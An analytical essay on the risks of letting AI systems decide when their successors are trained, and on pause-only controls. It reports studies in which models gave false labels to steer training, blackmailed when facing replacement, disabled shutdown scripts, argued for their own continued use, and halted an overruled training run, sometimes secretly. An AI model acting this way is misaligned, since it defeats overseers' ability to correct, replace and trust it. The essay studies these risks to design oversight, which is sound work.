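If a faulty AI designs a company's billing system, a better AI can find the faults later, but if the faulty AI also decides when and how to train that better AI, it may pass its own faults to the system that would have to correct them. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the agent that learned to skip security checks passed the same bad instruction to later versions, which still had it after practising on clean tasks.

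If each generation multiplies the size of a fault by 0.8, the fault shrinks to about a third of its original size after five generations, while a factor of 1.2 makes it grow to about two and a half times its original size. Redwood Research hopes the factor would be below 1. It is fairly confident that something like the basin it describes exists, but unsure how hard it would be to get into. A developer that had watched only one generation would struggle to tell 0.8 from 1.2. Starting the next run early would make this harder and leave less time to repair any faults people had found.

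Wrongly labeling a decision "reversible" could also do a lot of damage. Under the plans described at the outset, people check only the decisions they can't reverse, so they wouldn't check one that was mislabeled this way.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 scheduling decisions in a year, of which 10 are irreversible, and it mislabels 5% of each kind. It would unnecessarily ask people to review about 50 reversible decisions a year, and would make an irreversible one without review about once every two years. That might be tolerable, but the errors would probably be concentrated in the decisions that most needed review. A training run looks reversible when everyone expects a modest result, but the residual loss will usually be larger if the model turns out far more capable than expected.

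The AI may also care what effect its label will have. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tested this with 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. They asked other models to label whether the Claude model had followed the instruction, and the right answer was always no. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label about 86% of the time when told the truthful label would help train future models out of such refusals. It did so about 17% of the time when told the false label would have that effect.

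A stricter definition of the label cut Mythos Preview's errors to about 7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. Some Claude models still gave wrong labels even with an explicit option to decline. Models from other companies did much better, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about.

The experiment did not cover reversibility, but an AI that wanted a training run to go ahead, or to stop, would be in a similar position to these judges. It would be safer for people to decide in advance which kinds of decision are irreversible, and to always count starting to train a more capable model as one of them, even if the AI expects only a modest result.

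### An AI's stake in its successor

A person who chooses the date of their own replacement has an obvious conflict of interest. An AI might have one too, but its effect is harder to predict, because the AI might act to stay in use or to make sure that later systems share its values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question that illustrates the difference between these motives. A model designing its successor must choose between following the official specification, even if its own preferences disappear, and secretly giving the successor those preferences.

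An AI with a large role in training its successor might expect to pass on its values. This would give it a reason to start early, because the successor would pursue the same aims with more ability. If the AI had no role, it might expect the successor to have other values and so have a reason to delay. Keeping an AI away from its successor's training data is sensible for other reasons, but it could replace a bias towards starting early with one towards delay.

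A well-behaved AI might also delay training its successor because it thought the safeguards were poor. Since well-behaved and misaligned AIs would both ask for more time and more tests, a request for delay is not much evidence that an AI is well-behaved.

In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025, models read the emails of a fictional company. A model could discover that another AI agent with different goals would replace it, or that the company was changing direction, according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026). Some models resorted to simulated blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, and says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the same test.

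That is a large improvement, but it depends on how the developer trains the model. In the longer research post of the same title, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations, which lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. They got the same result from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

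Training a model on cases that closely resemble a test can improve its score without making it much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in a blackmail test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The perfect scores of models without such training are better evidence of safety, though the test still covers blackmail rather than decisions about when to train a successor.

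Other developers' models showed similar problems in 2025. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to the decision to train a successor. Migliarini and colleagues asked models to judge a proposed software upgrade, sometimes as the system in use and sometimes as the candidate to replace it. They counted it as a sign of self-preservation if a model invented costs of switching when it was the system in use but dismissed the same costs when it was the candidate. A developer could swap the roles in the same way for any AI that advises it about a successor, and check whether the advice changes.

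An AI's reasons for a self-serving delay can sound ordinary. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to value its own continued operation. In one test, it ran a university help desk during a move to new accounts. The user kept asking for a short incident note, but the model recommended keeping itself available throughout the move, citing its experience with the problems so far and the risks of the transition. It neither refused nor lied. A good employee might have said the same, so a manager would find it hard to spot the bias from one recommendation.

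Newer models sometimes stop training runs without permission. Lynch and colleagues placed 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory whose next training run would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. Earlier messages showed that the AI agent had objected and the project lead had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11 of those. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. But open interference was common. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, paused or changed the training run without permission in 13 of 20 trials, and told the team.

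The researchers had searched for a scenario that would provoke this behavior, so real rates are probably lower. Still, the results suggest that an AI with the power to halt training may use it for moral reasons that its developer has already considered and rejected. None of these tests gave a model the chance to have its successor trained sooner, so they can't show that models only ever delay.

### Research judgement in 2026

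Even an unbiased AI could choose the wrong time to train its successor. It would have to judge whether the evidence of safety is good enough, and the researchers best placed to judge this disagree.

Kirgis and colleagues tested something like this judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two case studies are limited evidence, but the agents seem to have been much better at doing the research than at judging whether it had answered the question.

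OpenAI's own claims are consistent with this. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under people who direct it and set the priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it doesn't claim to have one now.

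An intern of this kind could usefully check whether a planned training run meets a list of conditions. Deciding whether the list is adequate would take judgement that nobody has yet shown an AI to have.

It would be hard to show that an AI can make this decision well. A developer could give an AI the records of past runs up to a certain date, ask whether to start, wait or stop, and compare the answers with what happened. But there are few frontier training runs to test it on, and if the AI got 16 out of 20 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Nobody knows what would have happened if the cancelled runs had gone ahead, so the AI's answers on those runs can't be fully checked.

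### Letting an AI stop a run but not start one

One response is to let an AI delay or stop a training run, but allow only people to start one, extend it beyond the approved total or delete a model. The AI's mistakes would then mostly be needless delays, which people can end.

Suppose an AI is monitoring a pretraining run on 100,000 chips and stops it when the model's test answers suddenly change. Staff investigate for five days and find that the cause was a harmless bug in the test, so the delay was needless. At $2 an hour for each chip, which is about what Olmo 3's bill implies, the chips cost $4.8 million a day. If they stood idle, the company has lost $24 million. The staff then load the last checkpoint and continue the run.

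Suppose instead that an AI with the power to begin training runs starts one too early. The company had meant to wait six weeks for better security, but the AI judges the existing security good enough. Training the new model would take 47 days and ten times as much computation as the company's best model did. Managers discover the run after ten days, stop it and erase everything. The company has lost $48 million of computing time, only twice the cost of the false alarm.

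But in less than five days the run had used as much computation as it took to train the company's best model, and by the tenth day it had used about twice as much. Even though unfinished checkpoints are weaker, servers that the company considered inadequately protected may have held a model better than its best one for part of that time. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the residual loss from the false alarm is little more than lost time, while the early start adds the risk of theft.

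An AI with the power to halt training could be wrong very often and still be worth having. If a justified stop prevented $10 billion of harm, the system would pay for itself even if only one stop in 400 was justified. In practice, staff would lose trust in the AI's warnings long before the 400th, so it would have to be right much more often than that.

Delaying a successor can also do harm. The successor might be safer than the model it replaces, or people might need it to find security holes before criminals do. Redwood Research notes that a developer might sometimes reduce the overall risk by going beyond the capability level at which it can be confident of alignment, for instance if it needs a certain capability quickly to slow down other developers. An AI allowed only to delay training would increase the overall risk if it intervened in such a case.

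The rule could also protect the AI already in use. For training data, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) defines resistance to shutdown or replacement to include trying to delay the decision. The rule would therefore permit an AI to do something that researchers elsewhere treat as a warning sign. An AI that could halt every run could veto its own replacement, and might use that power to bargain.

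People can override a delay only if they know about it, so the AI's permission has to be limited to delaying training openly and with stated reasons. In the simulated laboratory, nobody could have overridden the delay caused by Gemini's hidden interference, because the team believed that the run had gone as planned. The AI should therefore be able to send a stop signal but have no access to the training code or data. The stop must also save the latest checkpoint, because an AI that could erase it could in effect delete the model being trained.

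People also need a way to restart the run without going through the AI, and someone other than the AI to assess its reasons for the pause. Otherwise the AI could keep the run paused just by being more persuasive than they are.

A time limit on holds would address much of the remaining concern. If each hold lapsed after three days unless a named person extended it, and the AI could use four holds a year, it could delay training by at most 12 days a year without human agreement. That would cost the company about $58 million at the price given earlier. Nobody can set a similar upper limit on the loss from starting too early. The time limit would also stop an AI from blocking its successor indefinitely.

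If a stop is easy to override, managers racing competitors may overrule a justified one as readily as a needless one. The company could require them to give an outside evaluator written reasons before restarting. That would slow them down a little and leave a record, but they could still make the wrong choice.

People are probably too slow to approve every small experiment, so an AI could reasonably start those within a fixed budget. Training a successor is a less frequent decision. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or roughly one a month, and people can make a monthly decision without holding up much research. That would be harder if AI systems sped up the work so much that a new model was ready to train every few days, and people would also have much less time to examine the last one.
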